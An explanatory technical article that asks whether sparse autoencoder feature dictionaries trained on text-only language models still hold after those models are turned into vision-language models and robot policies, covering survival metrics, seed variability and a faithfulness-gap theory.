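# Do sparse autoencoders trained on a text-only language model still work after the model learns images and robot actions?

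## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what changes when a language model becomes a robot policy?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. When a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that are hard to interpret directly. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the wording of an email scam. Researchers use features to find out what a model represents, and they add or remove them to see how its behaviour changes.

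A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its largest part, the backbone, usually started out as a language model, which engineers trained on text, then on images, then on recordings of robots at work. Several of these language models already have a public dictionary of features, made without robots in mind. Whether a researcher can use that dictionary unchanged on the policy depends on whether the features still point in the same directions, mean the same things and have the same effects.

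### Which dictionaries exist

Reusing existing dictionaries is tempting because training new ones takes a lot of computation and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to every layer of five Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in its comparison.

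Other groups have built on the same language models. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) pairs three vision-language models (language models that also take images) with the public dictionaries for the language models they are built on. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that starts from Gemma 3 4B.

| Public suite | Language models it covers | A later model with the same backbone |
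|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B (all layers), 27B (some layers) | PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | InternVL3.5-2B, a vision-language model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | π0.7, a robot policy |

An SAE fits one layer of one model, so it has to match the exact model, not just the model family. None of these four suites fits OpenVLA or π0.5, two policies that recur in interpretability research. OpenVLA contains Llama 2, but Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1. π0.5 contains a Gemma model whose last layer is 17, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026). Counting from zero, that makes 18 layers, whereas Gemma 2 2B has 26. Following features from text to robot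 in either policy therefore requires a smaller public SAE release for the original language model or a newly trained SAE.

π0.7 does have a match, with a complication. Gemma 3 4B is itself a vision-language model. McDougall and colleagues trained its SAEs on text, but the weights underneath were not those of a text-only model.

### Directions in the residual stream

All these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one running vector for each. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The vector is called the residual stream, and SAEs most often work on it. In Qwen3-1.7B it has 2,048 numbers per token. Later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through this stream. Lieberum and colleagues therefore conjecture that even a small error in it can harm the model's predictions,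 while a fairly large error in one layer's contribution may have little effect.

The working assumption behind SAEs is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents a concept by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream. The vector's direction identifies the concept, and the length of the added multiple gives the concept's strength. The hypothesis may not hold for everything a model computes, and Lieberum and colleagues claim evidence only for "a significant fraction" of activations.

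A stream of 2,048 numbers has room for only 2,048 perpendicular directions, far too few to give each concept its own in a model trained on much of the web. But it has room for vastly more directions that are *almost* perpendicular, and using these to represent concepts is called superposition. This works because any one token involves only a few concepts, so the small overlaps between directions rarely add up to much. As a result, each coordinate of the stream carries a little of many concepts. Recovering the concepts requires finding their directions, which aren't listed anywhere in the model.

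### How an SAE finds them

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers. The SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each of $M$ features is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$M$ is much larger than $n$. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, have about 32,000 features, sixteen for each dimension of the stream. Each feature has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which detects it, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which writes it. The column is called the feature's direction. The row and column usually start training as copies and then diverge. Later changes to the model can therefore make the row worse at detecting the feature while the column stays useful, or the reverse.

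Training minimises a loss with two terms. In the version that both Gemma Scope suites start from, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by $\lambda$. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features and copy it perfectly, and no single feature would need to represent anything.

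SAE designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$, which decides which features count as active:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative strengths to zero and relies on a penalty on the total strength to keep the number of active features down.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own learned threshold, passes any strength above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

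Qwen-Scope uses TopK, with $k$ at 50 or 100, and the Gemma suites use JumpReLU. The choice matters when the SAE receives activations unlike those it was trained on. A TopK SAE still keeps the $k$ strongest features, however poorly they fit. A JumpReLU SAE has fixed thresholds, so unfamiliar activations may switch on far too many features or hardly any.

Even on text, a dictionary covers only the kinds of token it trained on. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the two Gemma suites and Llama Scope left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text or fill empty space, and Qwen-Scope filtered out unusually large activations. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that a "dictionary of Gemma 2" describes only what Gemma 2 does on ordinary text.

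### Where labels come from

After training, a feature is an unlabeled pair of vectors. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails, which is active on fragments such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam". Language models can write these labels automatically, which is the only practical way to label millions of features. Researchers can also check which words become more likely when the feature's direction is present.

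Both routes depend on text. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that neither transfers cleanly to a robot policy, whose outputs are motor commands. A feature's label summarises the texts somebody looked at, so if the scam feature becomes active on a patch of a kitchen photograph, the label is at best a guess about what the feature is doing there.

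### From language model to robot policy

*OpenVLA* (2024) documents every stage of turning one language model into a robot policy. The starting model is Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on text. A text-trained dictionary would be fitted to the activations of this starting model.

The next step lets the backbone take images as input. A vision encoder, a separate network already trained on pictures, cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, here a small two-layer network, maps those vectors into the space of the backbone's token vectors. The backbone processes the resulting image tokens in the same sequence as the words. An image token doesn't have to match any entry in the vocabulary, because the projector can place it anywhere in the space that helps.

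To make the parts work together, the model is then trained to predict the next text token on about a million examples. These are images with questions or captions, along with some plain text. This produces Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model whose backbone weights differ slightly from Llama 2's.

Finally, the OpenVLA team trained this model on 970,000 robot demonstrations, each a recording of a robot arm carrying out an instruction. The model was trained on the full dataset 27 times, whereas language models are typically trained on their data once or twice. Since every demonstration contains many time steps, the robot stage was far longer than the image stage. The loss counted only the predicted actions, so it did not reward the model for staying good at text or for keeping its old features where they were.

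π0.5 took a gentler route. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, also started from a web-trained vision-language model, but they kept captioning, question answering and object localisation in the mix throughout robot training. One might expect more of the original features to survive such a diet, though the recipe alone does not settle it.

### Actions as tokens, actions as continuous motion

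The two policies also differ in how they output movements. OpenVLA writes each action as a sequence of seven tokens, one for each number that describes the movement. It divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins, and each bin number needs its own token. The Llama tokenizer has only 100 spare slots, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary. Robot actions therefore pass through the same layers and output vocabulary as words.

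π0.5 hands the job to an action expert, a second and smaller set of weights that processes only action tokens. The design comes from *π0* (2024). Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, put the expert at 300 million parameters, next to a 2.6-billion-parameter language model and a 400-million-parameter vision encoder. It produces motion by flow matching. In training, the developers blend a real sequence of actions $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

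$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and the expert learns to predict the difference between noise and action from the blend. In use it starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. What remains is a chunk of 50 future actions, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), with no bins and no vocabulary. At each layer the expert can attend to what the backbone has computed about the scene and the instruction. GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, keeps the two parts further apart: its action module is a separate network that reads the output of the backbone. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, call flow-matching experts the current default in frontier systems.

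The action expert of π0.5 started from random weights, and its residual stream has 1,024 numbers, while the backbone's has 2,048. Because the action expert was never a language model, it has no earlier text-trained dictionary to reuse, and the question of reuse applies only to the backbone.

Black and colleagues first trained the backbone of π0.5 itself for 280,000 steps to predict actions as discrete tokens, much as OpenVLA does but with a more compact code. They then added the expert and trained everything together for another 80,000 steps.

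### Changed inputs and changed weights

A model's activation $h(s;\theta)$ depends on the input $s$ and the weights $\theta$. A dictionary trained on text describes $h$ for text inputs and the original weights. Turning the language model into a robot policy changes both the inputs and the weights, and either change alone can make the dictionary stop working.

Attaching a vision encoder and a projector to a language model with frozen weights changes only the model's inputs, so every old feature still does what it did on text. But the image tokens may occupy parts of the activation space that the dictionary doesn't cover, and Batra and colleagues describe a gap between projected image tokens and the activations a language model normally produces. A word that follows an image can also draw on the image tokens, which makes its activation different from the one it would have in plain text.

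Now suppose a researcher trains the model further and runs it on the same texts as before, so that only the weights have changed. The model may still represent all the same concepts, but training may have rotated their directions, while the encoder rows still point in the old ones. Training can also make an old direction represent something else. This is harder to notice because the feature still activates and its label still looks right.

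Some robot policies come close to isolating the first change. Kadam and Parsa report that GR00T N1.5 keeps its vision-language backbone frozen throughout robot training. A dictionary trained on that backbone would therefore be applied to new scenes, but the backbone's weights would be the same. The next version, N1.6, unfreezes the top four layers. A dictionary for a lower layer would still be affected only by the changed inputs, while one for a top layer would be affected by both changes.

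Most developers do not freeze the backbone. When Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) froze it in their own architecture, in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, the robot succeeded at 0% of its tasks. They concluded that ordinary vision-language training does not give a backbone what it needs for robot control. N1.5 suggests that this does not always hold, although Nvidia documented that model only in release notes. Driess and colleagues propose "knowledge insulation", which stops the action expert's training signal from reaching the backbone. The backbone's weights still change, because it learns from discrete action tokens and image-text data. π0.7 uses this recipe.

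A typical policy differs from the original language model in both its weights and its inputs, so a dictionary that fails on robot scenes could have failed because of either change. One can isolate the change in weights by running the policy's backbone on plain text, or the change in inputs by feeding image tokens to the original language model.

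## How can one tell whether a feature has survived?

Suppose a researcher takes a text-trained dictionary that contains the scam feature described above and applies it to a model that has since learned images or robot actions. "The scam feature survived" could then mean any of four things:

- The old dictionary as a whole still reconstructs the model's activations.
- The model still represents scams along the same direction.
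- The feature is still active on scams and on little else, so its label holds.
- Removing or adding the feature still changes the model's output in the same way.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Similarly, tuning an SAE to do better on one measure can make it worse on another, so *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used test suite, scores reconstruction, concept detection and interpretability separately.

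### Does the dictionary still reconstruct the activations?

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. It can exceed 1 on unfamiliar activations. Explained variance is one minus FVU.

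FVU means little without the sparsity, $L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$, the average number of active features per token. If a dictionary that used 50 features per token now uses 500, a low FVU doesn't show that it still works.

FVU also treats every part of the activation as equally important, although the model may rely on some parts and ignore others. Loss recovered addresses this. A researcher runs the model three times on the same text: once untouched, once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, and once with zeros in its place. Each run gives an average next-token loss $L$. The score used in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is equivalent to

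$$\text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{untouched}}}{L_{\text{zeros}}-L_{\text{untouched}}}$$

Zeroing the layer scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. High scores are easy to get because zeroing a whole layer is so destructive. If the untouched model has a loss of 2 and the zeroed model has a loss of 12, a reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.5 still scores 95%, though a rise of 0.5 is a serious loss of ability. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs for language models, reports the increase in loss instead. For robot policies, the counterpart is the hooked success rate, which measures the share of tasks completed.

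All these numbers are averages over a whole dictionary, so one can learn little from them about single features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens had nearly the same loss recovered as the one trained on 500 million. But in one common design, BatchTopK, only 2.2% of its features closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 28.9% for the SAE trained on 50 million tokens. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well with mostly different features.

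Features can also disappear without much effect on the averages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) removed large groups of rarely active features from an SAE for GPT-2, and explained variance barely changed. A low FVU on a robot policy would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the scam feature has survived.

### Does the feature still point the same way?

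Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ in the old dictionary and $d_i'$ its direction in a dictionary for the changed model. The decoder cosine is

$$c_i = \frac{d_i\cdot d_i'}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_i'\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a feature's directions before and after the new training is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Computing it requires a second dictionary trained on the updated model, because the old dictionary is fixed and can't show how the model's own directions have changed.

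The researcher must also know which features to compare. A warm start usually keeps each feature at its old index, and Batra and colleagues check this by searching the whole old dictionary for a better match. If the second SAE started from random weights, its numbering is arbitrary, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

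The effect of a rotation depends on the cosine $c$ between a concept's old and new directions. Suppose the model now represents the concept with strength $a$ along the new direction, the encoder row has length one and points along the old direction, and there is no bias or interference from other features. The encoder then outputs $ac$ instead of $a$. Even the best reconstruction along the old direction misses a fraction $1-c^2$ of the squared length of the concept's vector.

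The table applies this to a concept of strength 1.1 and a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.0. Two of the cosines in the table come from Batra and colleagues. The first, 0.93, is the average cosine between two warm-started dictionaries that differed only in seed and data order. The second, 0.88, is roughly the cosine at which they start to count a feature in PaliGemma 2 as rotated.

| Cosine with the old direction | Angle | Energy missed | Strength read | Does the feature activate? |
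|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 0% | 1.10 | Yes |
| 0.93 | 22° | 13.5% | 1.02 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 28° | 22.6% | 0.97 | No |
| 0.70 | 46° | 51% | 0.77 | No |

At 0.88, the reading falls just below the threshold, so the SAE sets it to zero. A modest rotation can therefore stop a feature from detecting its concept, even though here the old direction could have captured 77% of the concept's energy.

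Weak activations are the first to be lost. With a cosine of 0.88, this feature misses every occurrence with a strength between 1.0 and 1.14, but still registers an occurrence of strength 2, at 1.76. Researchers can easily overlook this damage because they usually check a feature on the passages where it is most active. In a TopK SAE, a lower reading can push a feature out of the $k$ largest activations.

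### Is the feature still active on the same content?

To compare content, a researcher runs the same inputs through both models and compares the feature's strength token by token. If $f_i(t)$ is the strength on token $t$ before training and $f_i'(t)$ the strength afterwards, their agreement is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_t f_i(t)\,f_i'(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_i(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t f_i'(t)^2}}$$

This measure is 1 if the two sets of strengths are proportional and 0 if the feature is never active on the same token in both sets. Batra and colleagues also define a simpler measure, the change in average strength. It can miss a feature that has moved to entirely different content but is as active as before.

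A feature can keep its decoder direction and still come to respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, showed this with SAEs for vision encoders. Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder rows among the features, but kept the decoder directions unchanged. Every feature still had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its original, but it now responded to what another feature had detected. Li then removed each feature and its copy in turn, and the two removals didn't have a similar effect in any of 640 pairs.

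Batra and colleagues classify features by direction and content. A preserved feature keeps both, a rotated feature changes direction but keeps its content, and a repurposed feature changes both. None of these categories covers the hard-to-notice case described earlier, in which a feature keeps its direction but becomes active on different content.

Researchers can also test a feature's label by having a language model use it to predict which unseen passages activate the feature, then comparing the predictions with the actual activations. To test survival, they have to take the label written for the original model and score it on the model after its new training. A freshly written label would prove little, even if it scored well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic labels could score well for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that labels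 for an untrained SAE scored much worse than those for trained SAEs, but clearly above zero.

A moderate cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee that two features share a meaning. Ghosh and colleagues examined one pair with an average alignment between 0.4 and 0.6. One feature's label was about medical topics such as cancer, and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

### Does the feature still have the same effect?

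Ablation tests this by removing the feature and running the rest of the model. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, define the effect of feature $i$ as

$$\Delta_i(x) = \phi\big(\hat{x}-f_i(x)\,d_i\big)-\phi(\hat{x})$$

Here $\phi$ runs the later layers and returns the model's scores for each possible next token. Both terms start from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ because starting the second from the real activation $x$ would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error. This is a serious problem when an old dictionary reconstructs a new model's activations badly. In the reverse test, called steering, the researcher adds a multiple of $d_i$ and measures the change.

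The next step is to compare two effects. Li does this for matching features in two SAEs trained on the same vision encoder. If $\delta$ is the change in output from removing one feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

with both sums running over the same images. Li counts the effects as equivalent if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. An effect in the right direction but half the original size just passes. The same ratio could compare a feature before and after a model learns images, provided both versions produce comparable outputs. Robot actions make this harder, because an original language model has no motor commands to compare with.

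Li also gives a cheaper version that compares what the two features add at their own layer, without running the later ones:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1+r^2-2r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the agreement of activations and $r$ is the ratio of the two features' overall strengths. Small disagreements can together make a pair fail. With $r = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, a cosine of 0.93 gives an error of 0.14, and the pair passes. If $\rho$ is 0.9 instead, the error rises to 0.33 and the pair fails.

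In each of Li's three settings, this formula wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines alone. Li added the formula after seeing the first results, but it remained more accurate than the cosine rule on new images and a new sample of features. At the earliest layer tested, the formula took about a hundredth of a second per pair, while the full test took about one second. The formula still misses some cases. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

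Even in an unchanged model, a feature's effect can depend heavily on the context. Hoang and colleagues removed features from Gemma 2 2B across many prompts and found that few pushed the output in a consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly structured effects. Features involved in copying or following a rule mostly had scattered effects, presumably because the right output depends on what the model has to copy. A survival test should therefore compare effects prompt by prompt, using the same prompts before and after training. Otherwise, a feature may seem to have changed its function when only its context has changed.

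### How much do dictionaries differ when the model stays the same?

Randomness in SAE training complicates every comparison between two dictionaries. Training starts from random weights, and the random seed that sets them influences which features the SAE learns.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Ghosh and colleagues also use this criterion.) In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about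 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. If the two SAEs had come from a model before and after robot training, a researcher might well have concluded that the training destroyed the citation feature.

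Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for much of this. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, with roughly half the features returning in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. The features that rarely returned pointed in different directions each time, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, many different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface, and each training run may produce a different pair. They reproduced the effect with artificial data, though they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. More training helped only up to a point, as about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

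The 75% figure cannot be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions and used a different model and part of the network. Overlap also depends on the SAE. Both teams found ReLU SAEs much more stable than TopK SAEs, although in GPT-2 the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance at a similar sparsity. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. No single overlap figure can therefore serve as a baseline for every study.

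Feature effects also vary between seeds. Li paired features across SAEs trained on the same vision encoder, and the share of pairs with equivalent effects ranged from 12% to 70% across the three settings. In the worst setting, 208 of 512 pairs had different effects even though their encoder and decoder cosine similarities were above 0.7.

Suppose a researcher trains a new SAE from random weights on a robot policy and finds that it shares 35% of its features with the text-trained dictionary. If two SAEs trained on the original language model share only 42% of their features, then only seven points of the 65% mismatch are left to explain. A difference in the amount of training data could account for some of those seven points, given what Ghosh and colleagues found.

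### Which controls does a sound test need?

A transfer test needs four controls to separate changes in the model from accidents of SAE training:

- **A dictionary trained on the target model.** It should have the same design, size and sparsity as the old one, and it shows how well such a dictionary can do on that model. If it leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, an old dictionary that leaves 25% has transferred well.
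- **A second seed.** Two new dictionaries for the same model show how much disagreement comes from SAE training alone. Public suites are a poor substitute. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so they may agree more than independently trained SAEs would.
- **Random directions.** These show what a test gives by chance. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.7 is far above chance. For effects, Li matched features to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Batra and colleagues removed ten randomly chosen features from PaliGemma 2, which lowered its accuracy on spatial questions by less than half a point on average.
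- **The same extra SAE training on the unchanged base model.** Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start from the dictionary for the original model and continue training it to see how fine-tuning changed the features. This avoids the arbitrary numbering of a new SAE, but the extra training can move a direction even if the model has stayed the same. A researcher can measure this by training a second copy of the old dictionary for equally long on the original model, using the same text. Only movement beyond that of the second copy is evidence that the model changed. For images the control is harder to build, because the original language model needs a borrowed projector before it can process them at all.

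## Why does a dictionary fail when the activations shift?

Even if a language model's weights stay the same, a dictionary trained on its activations from English web pages may poorly reconstruct its activations from financial filings or French text, or activate features whose labels no longer fit. Feeding image tokens into a frozen model is a more extreme case of the same change in inputs, but most of the theory and experiments so far concern text.

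### The faithfulness gap

Activations don't fill their space evenly. Some directions carry far more of their squared length, or energy, than others, and the busiest directions depend on the input. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, built a theory of dictionary failure on this fact. It starts from the second-moment matrix of the activations $x$:

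$$S = \mathbb{E}[\,x x^{\top}]$$

The eigenvectors of $S$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average energy along its direction. The $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace, which holds more energy than any other $r$-dimensional subspace. The dictionary also has a subspace, spanned by the top $r$ left singular vectors of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which are the directions along which its decoder columns are most concentrated.

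Let $P_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the active subspace for the new inputs, and $P_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the dictionary's subspace. The faithfulness gap is the distance between them:

$$\Delta = \lVert P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

The norm with subscript $F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

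Lim and colleagues prove two propositions. One limits how far the active subspace can move. If $P_{\text{old}}$ projects onto the active subspace for the old inputs, then

$$\lVert P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}} \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}}\,\lVert S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{old}}$ is the drop from the $r$-th eigenvalue of $S_{\text{old}}$ to the next. When this drop is large, activations on the old inputs were clearly larger along the active directions than along the rest, and a small change in the second-moment matrix moves the active subspace only a little. When it is small, a slight change in the data can swap directions in and out of the active subspace. For a dictionary whose subspace matches the old active subspace, this bound also limits the faithfulness gap.

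The other proposition gives the cost of a gap. Let $L(P) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - Px \rVert_2^2$ be the energy that a projection misses on the new inputs. No subspace of dimension $r$ misses less than the active one, so $L(P_{\text{new}})$ is unavoidable. The extra loss satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(P_{\text{dict}}) - L(P_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_n}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

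where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_n$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $S_{\text{new}}$, and $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ is its drop after the $r$-th. If that drop is positive, any gap costs something, and both limits grow with the square of the gap.

A case with two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose the new activations have an energy of 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular one, and the dictionary has a single direction to work with. Pointing it along the busy direction loses only the 1. If it is turned by 30° instead, it loses

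$$9\sin^2 30^\circ + 1\cos^2 30^\circ = 2.25 + 0.75 = 3$$

The unavoidable loss is still 1, and misalignment adds $(9-1)\times\sin^2 30^\circ = 2$. The gap is $\sqrt{2\sin^2 30^\circ} \approx 0.71$, and in two dimensions both limits in the second proposition equal exactly 2. The first proposition is looser. If the old activations had the same two energies, with the higher-energy direction along the dictionary's, it would allow a gap of 1.41, twice the actual one. The added loss depends on the energies as well as the angle. If both energies were 5, a turn of any size would add no loss.

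Lim and colleagues first checked the theory on a small artificial network by gradually rotating and stretching its inputs. The gap and the unchanged SAE's reconstruction error rose together.

### How far does the theory reach?

The results for real language models are less clear-cut. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B and measured the gap with $r = 64$, which makes the largest possible gap 11.31. For the shifted text, they used web pages newer than the model, company filings, and prompts designed to provoke hallucinations.

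| Model | Text like the training data | Newer web pages | Company filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The gap is already close to its maximum with no shift. A gap of 9.76 means the two subspaces overlap by about 26%. For the filings, the overlap in GPT-2 falls to 6%, slightly less than the 8% expected from two random subspaces of that size.

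These SAEs remain useful on filings despite the large gap, so the gap does not determine how well an SAE works. In Pythia, replacing the real activation with the reconstruction changed the next-token loss by about 0.025 on text like the training data and by between 0.017 and 0.025 on the three shifted sets. In GPT-2, the gap was almost the same for the filings and the hallucination prompts, but the loss changed by 0.009 on the filings and 0.041 on the prompts.

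The likely reason is that a large dictionary can span more than 64 dimensions. The Pythia SAE has 65,536 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, easily enough to span the whole space. Projecting onto the whole space loses nothing, whatever the inputs are. A gap can appear only if the projection is limited to the decoder's top few directions. Those directions show where features are crowded together, but not which features the model uses often, because a feature active once in a million tokens counts about as much as one active on every page.

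Unusually large activations can distort the active subspace, which is the other side of the comparison. If one token in a hundred has an activation 30 times as long as the rest, it contributes about 90% of the energy (the summed squared length). The active subspace then mostly describes those few tokens, which several public suites left out of SAE training.

Closing the gap is not enough either. Lim and colleagues rotated the dictionary of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, until the gap was zero. The share of the model's output that depended on the most important features fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on their scale. This was a harsh test, because the rotation also discarded everything outside 32 dimensions. Their full repair method also refits the decoder, and it did better than the original dictionary.

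Their own analysis leaves room for such results. If the loss changes smoothly with the activation, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{change in loss}| \le K\left(\sqrt{L(P_{\text{dict}})} + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_{\text{dict}}\,x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}\right)$$

for some constant $K$. The faithfulness gap affects the first term. The second is the distance between the projection and what the SAE actually outputs, and it depends on which features the encoder activates and how strongly. For a dictionary that spans the whole space, the first term vanishes and the second is simply the SAE's reconstruction error.

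The theory also assumes a fixed model. One could still compute the gap after fine-tuning, but it wouldn't reflect changes inside the active subspace. Suppose training swaps the directions of two equally common concepts within that subspace. The subspace and the gap stay the same, but both features now detect the wrong concept. The theory is therefore a better fit for a frozen backbone that receives image tokens than for a robot policy whose backbone has been trained further.

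### What goes wrong in the encoder

The encoder can fail even if every direction in the dictionary is still correct. The simplest case is when the new activations point in the same directions as the old ones but are a fifth shorter. The active subspace is the same, so the faithfulness gap is too. But a concept that used to register at 1.1 now registers at 0.88 (ignoring biases), so a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.0 doesn't activate. If the activations are instead twice as long, a stray overlap of 0.6 becomes 1.2 and activates a feature unrelated to the text. A TopK SAE is less sensitive to length, since scaling all the activations equally doesn't change which features are strongest. But it keeps a fixed number of features per token, so if the new inputs involve more concepts per token than the old ones, it has to drop some of them.

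The encoder can also activate a feature on something new. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a way to detect this without labels or a second dictionary. It relies on the property that, in a well-trained dictionary, no feature should be active only when some other feature is. If a dictionary had one feature for dogs and another for labradors, every labrador would activate both, and the SAE would incur a penalty for each. The penalty is smaller if a single feature represents both "labrador" and "dog", so training removes the nesting, and the dog feature ends up inactive on labradors.

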